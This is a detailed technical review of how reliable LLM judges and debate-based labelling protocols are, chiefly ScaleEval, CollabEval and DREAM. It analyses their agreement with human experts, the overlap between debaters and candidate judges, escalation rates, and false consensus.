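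Developers can also fit a judge to a benchmark without any leak, by adjusting its instructions until the score goes up. To guard against this, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) develops its judge's instructions on 500 items from RewardBench 2 and tests them on the other 1,263. This checks whether the instructions work on unseen items of the same kind, but not whether they work for a different criterion.

Even an uncontaminated benchmark stops being useful once most judges score near the top. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) includes a task in which judges classify answers by accuracy. The judges' overall accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.8% with each of the three prompts. With the shortest prompt, 359 of their 406 errors were on the about 8% of items that the benchmark marks as ambiguous.

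Almost all the information about which judge is better therefore comes from the small group of ambiguous items. At default settings, GLM-5.3 (an open model from Zhipu) scored 96.7% overall and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 96.5%, but on the ambiguous items GLM-5.3 scored 60.3% and Haiku scored 70.2%. Someone choosing by the overall score would see almost no difference. However, some of the ambiguous items may have no definite right answer.

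MT-Bench has a lower ceiling because its labels are individual opinions. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of the items that people had not called a tie. GPT-4 scored 85% in 2023 under a slightly different rule for ties. Scores on JudgeBench rose very sharply over the same three years, so the lack of progress on MT-Bench is probably due more to the labels than to the judges.

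### Whether a high rank carries over

For someone with a new task, the value of a benchmark depends on whether the judges at the top will also agree best with people on that task. Norman and colleagues ran the same 21 judges on several benchmarks, which gives a partial answer. Some of the ranks changed a great deal:

| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench (rank) | Kappa on JudgeBench (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) |
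| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.435 (15) | 0.653 (7) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) |

Across all 21 judges, the Spearman correlation between the published kappas on JudgeBench and MT-Bench is 0.51. Between JudgeBench and the first RewardBench, it is 0.89. A judge's rank on one benchmark where most answers are either right or wrong was a good guide to its rank on another, but a much poorer guide to its agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench.

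The correlation of 0.51 makes the practical problem look worse than it is. The judges score so close together on MT-Bench that small differences, some of them probably noise, move a judge several places in the ranking. MiniMax M2.7 scores only 0.035 lower in kappa than Llama 3.3 70B on MT-Bench, but 0.43 higher on JudgeBench. If the type of task is uncertain, JudgeBench, the correctness benchmark, is the safer guide.

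*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar loss of advantage on a different kind of task, judging preference pairs about safety. Frontier models were more accurate judges than smaller open ones on RewardBench, but they lost most of that lead on the safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. A team that paid for a frontier judge because of its RewardBench score might have gained little accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF.

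Researchers have also compared reward models' benchmark scores with their results in use. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other tests. The models' average results correlated at 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. However, when the researchers used 17 reward models to train a language model, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark gave similarly good results, and some high scorers did badly. The largest drops came when the reward model and the model in training had different starting points, such as two separately fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to give worse results after training. Most of these outcomes are test scores, so they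 don't show whether a judge will agree with people about a new criterion.

MT-Bench isn't a new task either, since its questions have been public since 2023. A direct test still needs labels for the new task. If the task has checkable answers, a team can produce those labels with the JudgeBench procedure, using its own questions and responses from the models it wants to compare. But a company that wants to know whether its support agent sounds patient has no answer key, so someone or something has to decide which response is right.

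## ScaleEval: debate labels with people as a fallback

ScaleEval has language models debate to produce reference labels and asks a person to decide only when the debaters fail to agree. Chern and colleagues released it in January 2024 for tasks that no benchmark covers and that would take too long to label by hand. A user supplies prompts, responses from two systems and a criterion, and gets back labels for testing any number of candidate judges.

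### How a debate produces a label

Each verdict is a pairwise comparison: 1 means that the first response is better, −1 that the second is better, and 0 that neither is. In round 0, debater $j$ receives the criterion $c$, the prompt $p_i$ and the two responses, and returns a verdict with reasons:

$$a_{ij}^{(0)} = A_j(c,\; p_i,\; r_{1,i},\; r_{2,i},\; \varnothing)$$

The empty set shows that the debater has not seen anyone else's opinion. In each later round $d$, it also receives what all $m$ debaters wrote in the round before, and either keeps or changes its verdict:

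$$a_{ij}^{(d)} = A_j\big(c,\; p_i,\; r_{1,i},\; r_{2,i},\; \{a_{i1}^{(d-1)}, \ldots, a_{im}^{(d-1)}\}\big)$$

After $D$ rounds, counting the first, the reference label $g_i$ depends only on the final verdicts $v_{i1}, \ldots, v_{im}$:

$$g_i = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } v_{i1} = \cdots = v_{im} = v \\ h_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $h_i$ is the verdict of a person who has read the debaters' reports. A candidate judge then evaluates the same items alone. Its score is its agreement rate with the labels $g_i$, or the coarser system-level agreement if only the overall winner matters.

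The round 0 prompt instructs each debater to write a step-by-step explanation of at most 150 words and then choose the first submission, the second or neither. In the discussion rounds, the prompt identifies which speaker the debater is and instructs it to comment on the other speakers' evaluations, then decide whether to change its own answer. Unlike CourtEval, ScaleEval does not assign any debater the role of critic or defender.

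Each criterion consists of five short descriptions, ranging from "Not Helpful" to "Highly Helpful" in the case of helpfulness. The research group publishes the program on its GitHub account, GAIR-NLP, with four sample criteria, and users can add more by writing their own descriptions. Each description applies to a single response, but the debaters have to choose between two. If both responses fit the same description, each debater has to decide for itself whether the remaining difference matters.

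To limit position bias, Chern and colleagues randomise the order of the two responses and the order in which the debaters speak. Over a set of items, this prevents a preference for the first response from favouring either system. A single label may still depend on the order, and checking this would require a second debate with the responses swapped.

### One item in two rounds

Suppose that a user asks how to save a rusty cast-iron pan and that the criterion is helpfulness. In three sentences, the first response explains how to scrub off the rust, dry the pan, rub it with oil and bake it for an hour. The second response is longer and friendlier, and it explains why iron rusts, but it ends by advising the user to leave the pan in water overnight, which would make the rust worse. With two rounds, the debate might go like this:

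| Debater | Round 0 | Round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, because soaking would bring the rust back | 1, because nobody has defended the soaking |
| B | −1, because the second response is more thorough | 1, because A's point outweighs the extra detail |
| C | −1, because the second response explains the cause | 1, because harmful advice isn't helpful |

The reference label is 1, so a candidate judge that prefers the second response is marked wrong on this item. If C had kept its first verdict, a person would have read all six statements and chosen the label.

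A was outnumbered in round 0 and might instead have given in, for instance because the others praised the second response with more confidence. All three would then have agreed on −1, a false consensus. The consensus rule uses only the final verdicts, so it can't distinguish whether agreement came from a good argument or from a debater giving in.

### The check against experts

To test whether debate labels match human ones, Chern and colleagues collected 160 prompts, 40 each for brainstorming, coding, mathematics and writing. Most came from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and the rest from collections of programming and arithmetic problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Instant and Gemini Pro wrote the responses. Chern and colleagues chose these three models because they were similar in quality, which makes the comparisons harder than in MT-Bench, where the models varied widely in quality.

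The debaters were the December 2023 versions of GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experts were seven students at Carnegie Mellon University. Three students who knew the subject handled each scenario, so some must have served in more than one group. The experts saw the same prompts, responses and criteria as the debaters.

The table gives the agreement rate with the experts for each pair of systems. The first figure in each cell is for ScaleEval and the second is for GPT-4 Turbo judging alone.

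| Scenario and criterion | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Instant | Claude Instant and Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming, helpfulness | 60.0% / 63.3% | 66.7% / 53.3% | 73.3% / 60.0% |
| Coding, interpretability | 73.3% / 70.0% | 83.3% / 60.0% | 83.3% / 73.3% |
| Mathematics, reasoning | 86.7% / 60.0% | 76.7% / 66.7% | 86.7% / 76.7% |
| Writing, creativity | 70.0% / 66.7% | 73.3% / 63.3% | 76.7% / 66.7% |

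Averaged over the twelve cells, ScaleEval agrees with the experts 76% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo alone agrees 65% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo does better only in the first cell, by a single item. The other two debaters, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, do much worse alone. Each averages 46%, where choosing among the three verdicts at random would give 33%. It is surprising that combining two such weak judges with a better one produces labels that agree with the experts 11 points more often than the better judge's own.

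The gain was 16 points in mathematics, 12 in coding, and 8 in both brainstorming and writing. Chern and colleagues attribute the high agreement in coding and mathematics to clearer answers. That would make sense, since a debater can show the others a wrong step in a calculation but can't prove that a poem is more creative. Debate therefore helped most on the kind of task where a team could often use an answer key instead. For a criterion such as patience or tone, the brainstorming and writing results are the better guide. ScaleEval matched the experts on 67% of brainstorming comparisons and 73% of writing comparisons.

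The samples are small, apparently 30 expert verdicts per cell, since every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/30. The best result, 26 out of 30, has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.70 to 0.95, and the worst, 18 out of 30, has one of about 0.42 to 0.75. A single cell is therefore too little evidence to conclude that debate works better for one criterion than for another.

The total number of comparisons is also unclear. Chern and colleagues describe 30 comparisons in each of the four scenarios, or 120 final judgements, but twelve cells of 30 make 360. If the 120 were split across three pairs of systems, each cell would have ten, and ten comparisons with one verdict each cannot produce a rate of 63.3%. The experts may have compared all three pairs of responses for each of 30 prompts, or they may have compared ten items per cell, with the three experts' verdicts counted separately.

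The difference affects how far we can trust the 11-point lead. The lead's margin of error is about 7 points with 360 independent comparisons and about 11 with 120. Both margins treat the two sets of verdicts as independent samples, and an item-by-item analysis would probably give narrower ones. The lead appears in eleven of the twelve cells, which would be unlikely by chance alone, but the cells share prompts and responses, so they are not twelve separate experiments.

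The 76% agreement rate also needs to be compared with agreement among the experts. Chern and colleagues plot the experts' Fleiss' kappa in each cell, but they don't discuss it in the text or convert it to an agreement rate, and they don't give a kappa between ScaleEval and the experts. They also don't explain how they combined three experts' verdicts into one final judgement. There were three possible verdicts, so if each expert chose a different one, there was no majority. GPT-4 matched people on 66% of the first answers in MT-Bench when ties counted, close to GPT-4 Turbo's 65% here, so the experts' labels were probably not unusually noisy.

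In every scenario, the experts and ScaleEval preferred the same system overall from each pair. For example, both preferred Gemini Pro to Claude Instant in all scenarios, and both preferred GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini Pro in mathematics and writing but not in brainstorming and coding. This is good evidence that debate labels can show which system is better, even when the systems are of similar quality. But a reference set for candidate judges also has to be right on individual items.

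### Ranking four candidate judges

In the second experiment, Chern and colleagues treated the debate labels as correct and tested four candidate judges against them, the three debaters and Auto-J. All four compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with Claude Instant on eight kinds of prompt. Six of the eight were judged on two criteria and the rest on one, which makes 14 combinations of 40 prompts each.

| Candidate judge | Mean agreement | Lowest | Highest |
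|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.0% | 60.0% | 87.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.9% | 47.5% | 75.0% |
| Auto-J | 61.9% | 35.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude 2 | 60.7% | 50.0% | 75.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo's lead of 15 points, or 84 of the 560 verdicts, is hard to attribute to sampling luck. The order of the other three is much less certain, because only 12 verdicts separate second place from fourth.

The results for single combinations support even weaker conclusions, because a rate based on 40 items has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. Chern and colleagues call Auto-J the most capable judge of helpfulness for answers to "judgement" prompts, which ask for inferences and opinions, but it matched 30 of the 40 labels there and GPT-4 Turbo matched 29. They also suggest saving money by using Claude 2 for coding, and GPT-3.5 Turbo or Auto-J where their results are comparable to GPT-4 Turbo's. With so few items,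 judges that differ in quality could still have comparable results.

Only four of the 14 combinations were also checked against experts. The other ten, including everything on dialogue, general knowledge and science, have no expert verdicts to confirm the debate labels. Chern and colleagues designed ScaleEval for new tasks, so its users will normally have no expert verdicts either. Agreement with the experts ranged from 60% to 87% across the cells they checked, and a user with a new task doesn't know where in that range agreement would fall, or whether it would fall outside it.

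### Damaging the criterion

A third experiment tested how much the candidate judges depend on the criterion's wording. Chern and colleagues damaged the five descriptions in several ways and compared the judges' new verdicts with the debate labels. The table shows the mean agreement over the four combinations with expert checks, again for GPT-3.5 Turbo against Claude Instant.

| Wording of the criterion | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 2 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
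|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9% | 55.6% | 56.3% |
| Shortened: no opening label such as "Highly Helpful" | 66.3% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| Gibberish: symbols in place of many letters | 61.9% | 26.9% | 48.8% |
| Shuffled: the words in random order | 61.9% | 36.3% | 53.1% |
| Flipped: every word spelled backwards | 69.4% | 26.9% | 47.5% |
| Masked: gaps in place of letters | 63.1% | 21.9% | 43.8% |

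Claude 2's agreement rate fell the most, largely because it refused to answer. With the gibberish and masked criteria, it declined about half of the questions, saying it could not tell what to assess. If refusals counted as disagreements and it answered half of the gibberish items, it matched the debate on about 54% of the ones it answered, nearly the same rate as with the original wording. Refusing to apply an unreadable criterion is reasonable for a judge, but it lowers the agreement rate as much as a wrong verdict does.

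Oddly, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell by 11 points with the shortened criterion, more than when every word was backwards, even though the shortened descriptions are perfectly readable and have lost only a label of a word or two. One explanation is that the scale's labels help a judge to apply it. Another is that the drop may come from GPT-4 Turbo's own part in the debate. If the debaters used the original wording, GPT-4 Turbo had already answered nearly the same prompt as a debater when it was first tested as a judge, and it probably gave many of the same verdicts. Any change of wording would make its verdicts differ more from its earlier ones, so its agreement with the debate would fall even if the new verdicts were just as good. Comparing the new verdicts with the experts' labels would separate the two explanations, but Chern and colleagues compare them only with the debate labels.

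### Debaters as candidate judges

Three of the four candidate judges had helped to produce the labels that they then had to match. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that three debaters each choose the better of two responses 70% of the time, independently, and that the majority verdict becomes the label. A debater differs from the label only when the other two both disagree with it:

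$$0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$$

It therefore scores 79%. The majority is right 78.4% of the time, so an outside judge that is also right 70% of the time will match the label at a rate of

$$0.7 \times 0.784 + 0.3 \times 0.216 \approx 0.61$$

The two judges are equally good, but one appears 18 points better because it took part in the vote. ScaleEval uses consensus after discussion rather than a majority vote, so the size of the advantage will differ. It could be larger for a debater that tends to persuade the others.

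The published results allow a rough test. The table averages the four combinations for which Chern and colleagues report both kinds of agreement, on comparisons between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Instant. (They give two slightly different values for GPT-4 Turbo on writing, and the average here uses the lower one.)

| Candidate judge | Agreement with debate labels | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
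| GPT-4 Turbo | 76% | 65% |
| Claude 2 | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 38% |

All three score 11 to 18 points higher when the debate supplies the labels. The largest single gap is GPT-3.5 Turbo's on brainstorming, where it matched 65% of the debate labels and 27% of the experts' verdicts. GPT-3.5 Turbo also wrote one response in every pair and took part in the debates, in addition to being one of the judges tested.

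The overlap may not explain the whole difference. The debate labels cover 40 prompts per combination and the expert verdicts cover 30. The experts also make mistakes, which lower every judge's agreement with them. Random mistakes pull agreement towards the level of chance, so they should lower the best judge's score the most. But the best judge, GPT-4 Turbo, lost 11 points, while the worst, GPT-3.5 Turbo, lost 18. This suggests that noise isn't the only cause, though the samples are too small to be sure. Auto-J would have been a useful control because it took no part in the debates, but the comparison with experts doesn't include it. If it had lost as much as the others when experts supplied the labels, the overlap would be an unlikely cause.

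Even without any overlap, a score against debate labels puts only loose limits on a judge's agreement with experts. If a judge differs from the debate on a share $x$ of the items, and the debate differs from the experts on a share $y$ of the same items, the judge's agreement with the experts must lie between

$$1 - (x + y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - |x - y|$$

In these four combinations, GPT-4 Turbo differed from the debate on about 24% of items, and the debate differed from the experts on about 28%. GPT-4 Turbo could therefore have agreed with the experts on anywhere from 49% to 96% of items. The true figure is near 49% if the model makes the same mistakes as the debate, and near 96% if it disagrees with the debate mostly where the debate is wrong. A model that took part in the debate is more likely to share the debate's mistakes than one that didn't.

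The overlap did not lead to the wrong choice of judge, because GPT-4 Turbo leads by about 20 points with either set of labels. The other two judges change places, but their scores against the debate labels are too close for their order to mean much. The overlap matters more to anyone who reads the scores as measures of reliability. A developer who required 75% agreement would have approved GPT-4 Turbo based on the debate labels but rejected it based on the experts' verdicts.

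The remedy is to keep debaters out of the list of candidates. If a team has access to only a few strong models, it can run a separate debate for each candidate and leave that candidate out. This takes more computing time but no extra human work. Models from the same company may still share habits, so a debate that includes one version of Claude may favour a candidate that is another version.

### How much work people still do

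The main argument for ScaleEval is that it reduces human work, but Chern and colleagues don't measure the saving. They don't report the escalation rate, which is the share of items on which the debaters failed to agree, or how many rounds the debates lasted.

The size of the saving also depends on the comparison. Three annotators who each label 300 hard comparisons at the speed measured for SAGE need 156 hours, and one annotator needs 52. If the debaters fail to agree on a share $e$ of the items and one person decides each of those, the work takes

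$$52e \text{ hours}$$

at the same speed. With an escalation rate of 20%, that is about 10 hours, and with 50% it is 26. The step from 156 hours to 52 has nothing to do with debate, since any team could save those hours by using one annotator. The remaining items are also likely to be slower than average, both because they are the ones on which the debaters could not agree and because the person has to read the debate. Three debaters who use their full 150 words in each of two rounds write 900 words, on top of the two responses.

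Reading the debate first may influence the person too. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4's reasons to labellers who had disagreed with it, the labellers wanted to change their vote in about a third of cases. In ScaleEval, the person reads arguments for at least two verdicts, which should help, but if two debaters disagree with the third, the person also sees which side has the majority. The check would be more independent if the person recorded a verdict before opening the debate.

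It is also uncertain what the 76% agreement with experts measures. Chern and colleagues define the procedure under test as the whole protocol, which includes the human decision on unresolved items. When they present the results, however, they describe them as the results of the multi-agent debate. Every cell has the same denominator of 30, so they don't seem to have dropped unresolved items. If people decided those items, some of the agreement in the table is agreement between one person and other people. With $a$ for agreement with the experts where the debaters reached consensus, and $h$ for agreement where a person decided:

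$$0.76 = (1 - e)\,a + e\,h$$

If people decided 10% of the items and matched the experts on 90% of those, the debaters' consensus matched the experts 74% of the time, and the human decisions hardly affect the result. If people decided 30%, the consensus figure falls to 70%. That is still above GPT-4 Turbo's 65%, but the 65% covers all items, including the difficult ones. GPT-4 Turbo would probably score higher on the items where the debaters reached consensus, so the debate's advantage could be small or even disappear. But if Chern and colleagues scored unresolved items as disagreements, the debate did better than the table shows.

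Nobody checks the items with consensus, so $a$ is the figure that a user of ScaleEval needs most. To report it, the developers would only have to mark each existing comparison as agreed or escalated and give separate results for the two groups. The results also lack a comparison with a plain vote, the majority verdict from round 0, so the gain over GPT-4 Turbo could come from the discussion, from pooling three opinions, or from the people.

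### Newer models

All three debaters are long out of date, and nobody seems to have published a replication of the expert check with newer models. The program changed little after its release. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, shows that the *ScaleEval* repository was created on 29 January 2024 and, as of March 2025, had last been changed on 15 February 2024. The protocol works with any models, but the 76% was measured with only these three. Stronger debaters would probably make fewer mistakes. They might also agree more often, including on wrong verdicts, so the escalation rate and the rate of false consensus could both change.

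*CollabEval* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes the method most similar to ScaleEval, but uses it to grade responses rather than to produce labels for testing other judges. Several models independently give verdicts with reasons and a confidence score, then discuss any disagreement for up to three rounds, stopping early if they agree or if no model changes its verdict. If they still disagree, a stronger model decides, whereas ScaleEval would call on a person. The debaters were Mistral Large, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the final decision. These models are newer than ScaleEval's but still date from 2024.

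Qian and colleagues tested CollabEval on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries that people had scored from 1 to 5. CollabEval matched the human score for relevance 49.5% of the time, compared with 47.7% for the best single model in their results. It led by 1.5 points on coherence and 0.1 on fluency. On consistency with the source article, Mistral Large alone did better, at 55.9% against 48.2%. These small gains are much less encouraging than ScaleEval's 11 points. They may also come partly from the final judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the comparison included only the debaters as single models.

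CollabEval gives some idea of how often the first verdicts coincide. Its debaters took an average of 2.07 to 2.34 rounds per summary, depending on the criterion. Even if that count includes the initial independent verdicts, which makes four rounds the maximum, the debaters must have disagreed at first on more than a third of the summaries. CollabEval's five-point scale leaves more room for disagreement than ScaleEval's choice between two responses, so ScaleEval's debaters may well disagree less often at first.

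*No-Human in the Loop* removes people altogether. It compares 36 models as judges of product recommendations and takes the reference labels from a majority vote among models.

Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) report a more pessimistic result in *Beyond Consensus*. They had six models, including GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Qwen3.5, score 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries from SummEval. In their main debate, they told one copy of the model to be strict and another to be lenient. After their first verdicts, the two copies read each other's scores and reasons for four rounds, and the final score was their average. The table shows the typical distance from the human scores on a five-point scale, measured by root mean square error, which weights large errors more heavily.

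| Procedure | Korean essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.644 | 0.682 |
| Debate without roles | 0.733 | 0.687 |
| Debate between a strict and a lenient judge | 0.935 | 0.813 |
| The strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.884 |

The debate with roles produced scores further from the human scores than a single judge did, and it ranked the essays and summaries less accurately. The strict judge prevailed, and the essays averaged 2.90 in the debate, compared with 3.35 from a single judge and 3.49 from people. On the essays, the error generally grew after the first exchange, as the debaters moved closer to each other but not to the human scores.

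ScaleEval does not assign strict or lenient roles, so the debate without roles is the closer match. That debate did almost as well as a single judge on the summaries and somewhat worse on the essays. But Song and colleagues used two copies of one model for it, and copies can gain less from discussion than the three different models in ScaleEval. They tried mixed pairs of models only with strict and lenient roles, and no pair beat the best single judge. Their results therefore don't show whether different models without roles, with a person deciding the cases they leave unresolved, would still outperform the best single model today.

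## DREAM: sending only disagreements to people

*Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes DREAM, a system that, like ScaleEval, sends only disagreements to people. Its debaters decide whether a text passage supports an answer to a question, rather than comparing responses or ranking judges. The paper reports the escalation rate, the share of cases sent to people, which is missing for ScaleEval.

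The labels are for search benchmarks, which contain questions, a large collection of passages, and labels that show which passages answer which questions. People can label only a small share of the passages, and the rest count as irrelevant. A search system therefore gets no credit for finding a good passage that nobody has labelled. Ban and colleagues built DREAM to find these passages.

### How two debaters label a passage

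Each item consists of a question, one or more accepted answers and a passage. The passage is relevant if it supports at least one of the answers. Both debaters are copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and they run at temperature 0, which removes almost all randomness from their output. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prompt assigns one debater the opinion that the passage is relevant and the other the opinion that it isn't.
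2. Each debater reads both opinions and the passage, quotes evidence, explains its reasoning in at most 100 words and answers yes or no. It may abandon its assigned opinion.
3. If the two answers match, the debate ends and the shared answer becomes the label.
4. If they differ, each debater reads the other's reasons and answers again.
5. If they still differ, three crowdworkers read the item together with the debaters' last arguments, and the majority decides.

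With $y_{i1}^{(d)}$ and $y_{i2}^{(d)}$ for the two answers on item $i$ in round $d$, and $h_i$ for the crowdworkers' verdict, the label is

$$g_i = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } y_{i1}^{(d)} = y_{i2}^{(d)} = v \text{ in round } 1 \text{ or, failing that, round } 2 \\ h_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Ban and colleagues assign opposite opinions to keep the debaters from agreeing before either has looked for evidence on the other side. The prompt also lists eight rules. One is that a passage that gives a specific example can't support a general definition. Another is that the passage must state the answer directly, without requiring common-sense reasoning.

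Most items never lead to an exchange of arguments. In the first round, the debaters see only the two opinions, without reasons, and the debate ends if their answers match. When Ban and colleagues labelled 116,622 items for their own benchmark, 90% ended this way. For those items, DREAM only checks whether one model gives the same answer whichever opinion the prompt assigns to it. The debaters exchanged arguments on the other 12,182 items and came to agree on two thirds of them.

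### The test against experts

For the main test, Ban and colleagues took 100 questions from each of seven collections and paired each question with one passage. Seven graduate-level specialists in language processing labelled the 700 items and found 212 relevant and 488 irrelevant passages. Because the classes are uneven, the results are in *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on the two classes:

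$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{relevant items labelled relevant}}{\text{all relevant items}} + \frac{\text{irrelevant items labelled irrelevant}}{\text{all irrelevant items}}\right)$$

A program that always answered "irrelevant" would be right on 70% of these items but would have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| Method | Accuracy on irrelevant items | Accuracy on relevant items | Balanced accuracy | Share sent to people |
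|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | 91.9% | 98.4% | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Three crowdworkers per item | 89.9% | 97.8% | 93.8% | 100% |
| One model | 50.2% | 97.5% | 73.9% | 0% |
| LARA | 74.5% | 89.6% | 82.1% | 3.5% |
| LARA | 76.1% | 91.6% | 83.9% | 12.5% |
| LARA | 80.2% | 95.3% | 87.8% | 25% |
| LARA | 94.1% | 98.4% | 96.3% | 50% |

The figures for DREAM and for LARA, which sends items to people when a model's confidence is low, cover only the items that each system labelled automatically. DREAM's balanced accuracy is 95.1% when the crowdworkers' decisions on the remaining 25 or so items are included. Its lead over the crowdworkers is too small to show that it is better, but on this task it did about as well with a small fraction of the human work.

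The comparison with a single model is much less fair. That model received a short prompt without the eight rules, so some of DREAM's 21-point lead may come from better instructions. The choice of test items also put the single model at a disadvantage. Before any debate, Ban and colleagues had three models read every candidate passage and dropped the 61% that all three called irrelevant. One of the three was the same Llama model with the same short prompt. The test items apparently come from the remaining passages, so they exclude many irrelevant passages that the single model would have labelled correctly. A single Llama with the debaters' instructions would be a better baseline.

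The reference labels have a weakness too, because they may lean towards the way Llama models read a passage. Ban and colleagues helped the experts by showing them reasons for and against each passage, but Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from the same family as the debaters, wrote those reasons.

### Disagreement or low confidence

LARA, which Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues (2024) present in *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments*, uses one model and takes its confidence from the probabilities that it assigns to the possible labels. The *margin* for an item is the gap between the two most likely labels:

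$$m_i = p_i(\text{first choice}) - p_i(\text{second choice})$$

LARA sends the item with the smallest margin to a person. Since a model's probabilities are often wrong, LARA also uses each human label to correct them. Suppose the model gives "relevant" a probability of 0.9 for a group of passages, but people judge half of those they check to be irrelevant. The correction lowers the margin from 0.8 to 0, so LARA sends the rest of the group to people first. When the budget for human labels runs out, LARA uses the corrected probabilities to label all remaining items.

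In Ban and colleagues' test, LARA had to send half of the items to people before it overtook DREAM. They conclude that disagreement is a better sign of a difficult item than low confidence is. But with 3.5% of the 700 items sent to people, LARA had only about 25 human labels to learn from. Takehi and colleagues designed LARA for much larger collections and tested it on four of 60,075 to 311,392 items, where 3.5% would be at least 2,100 labels. LARA also ran with a simple prompt. The gap could be much smaller in a test with thousands of items and the same instructions for both systems.

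LARA needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial providers don't offer, whereas DREAM relies on disagreement, which is visible in the output of any model. But LARA users can choose the share of items sent to people, while DREAM's share depends on the items. On Ban and colleagues' benchmark, it ranged from 1.3% for questions typed into Google to 4.4% for science questions. A team that can afford more human labels has no direct way to use them on DREAM's less certain agreements.

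One way around this is to ask the debaters how confident they are. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B debate multiple-choice exam questions and state a probability for every option. In 23.9% of the cases where the three models disagreed at first, they ended up agreeing unanimously on a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues then averaged the probabilities and passed a question to a person unless exactly one option was above a threshold. This rule flagged 81.9% of the 586 questions on which the debate ended in false consensus. Simpler rules, such as a minimum probability for the top answer, did about as well. The debaters' stated confidence can therefore still be informative after they have agreed. Setting the threshold requires questions with known answers, and Wang and colleagues set aside half of each subject's questions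 for this.

### More rounds, more debaters, other models

To choose the number of rounds, Ban and colleagues had another copy of Llama decide the unresolved items. Balanced accuracy was 90.0% after one round, 93.3% after two and 93.2% after three, so they stopped at two. When crowdworkers decided the unresolved items instead, balanced accuracy rose from 93.3% to 95.1%. Since only about 25 items were unresolved, this gap implies that the model made roughly 12 more mistakes on them than the crowdworkers did. The model can have done little better than guess on these items, so the ones escalated to people were ones it couldn't settle.

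Other debaters did not raise balanced accuracy either. The Qwen debaters here are copies of Qwen2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba.

| Debaters | Accuracy on irrelevant items | Accuracy on relevant items | Balanced accuracy | Escalation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Llamas | 91.9% | 98.4% | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Four Llamas | 97.2% | 91.4% | 94.3% | 11.2% |
| Two Llamas and two Qwens | 97.3% | 92.0% | 94.7% | 13.0% |
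| Two Qwens | 95.1% | 82.8% | 89.0% | 2.6% |
| Llama for, Qwen against | 95.8% | 88.7% | 92.3% | 6.6% |
| Qwen for, Llama against | 96.0% | 91.4% | 93.7% | 6.5% |

Llama tends to answer "relevant" and Qwen tends to answer "irrelevant". Two copies of the same model share its bias, so their agreement can't reveal it. Pairs that mixed the two models were more balanced, but Ban and colleagues found that Qwen's weaker results lowered the average. They recommend mixing models only when all of them are strong.

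Whether two Llamas are the best choice depends on the measure. Balanced accuracy gives both classes equal weight, but irrelevant passages are more than twice as common in the test set. If we weight the classes by their size, four Llamas label about 95.5% of items correctly and two Llamas about 93.9%. Four Llamas wrongly accept 2.8% of irrelevant passages, compared with 8.1% for two. Four Llamas also escalate three times as often, but a team that mainly wants to avoid false "relevant" labels might well accept that.

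More discussion did not reliably reduce false consensus. Ban and colleagues took 651 items on which the debaters had agreed in the first round and had the debaters continue to the fifth. The share of wrong agreements was 5.0% after round one, 3.9% after round two, and 5.0% to 5.1% after that. The drop in round two was about eight items, and DREAM doesn't benefit from it because it stops at the first agreement. In the later rounds, doubtful cases tended to move towards "irrelevant", whatever the right label was.

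Reversing the order of the assigned opinions is a more promising check. Ban and colleagues did this to see whether the first speaker has an advantage, and 22 of 676 labels changed, 14 in one direction and 8 in the other. They reasonably take this as a sign of stability, but on each of those 22 items the debaters agreed on opposite labels in the two runs, so one of the agreements must be wrong. A team could run every debate in both orders and send people the items whose labels change. This would double the computation and add about 3% of the items to the human workload.

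A low escalation rate is not evidence of accuracy. In the table above, the two Qwen models disagreed least and had the worst balanced accuracy. Debate can also remove disagreement without correcting mistakes. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), judges that voted independently were unanimous on only 25% of candidates, and a single round of debate eliminated the disagreement. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), when groups went from a two-to-one split to unanimity, they settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases, and that answer was sometimes wrong.

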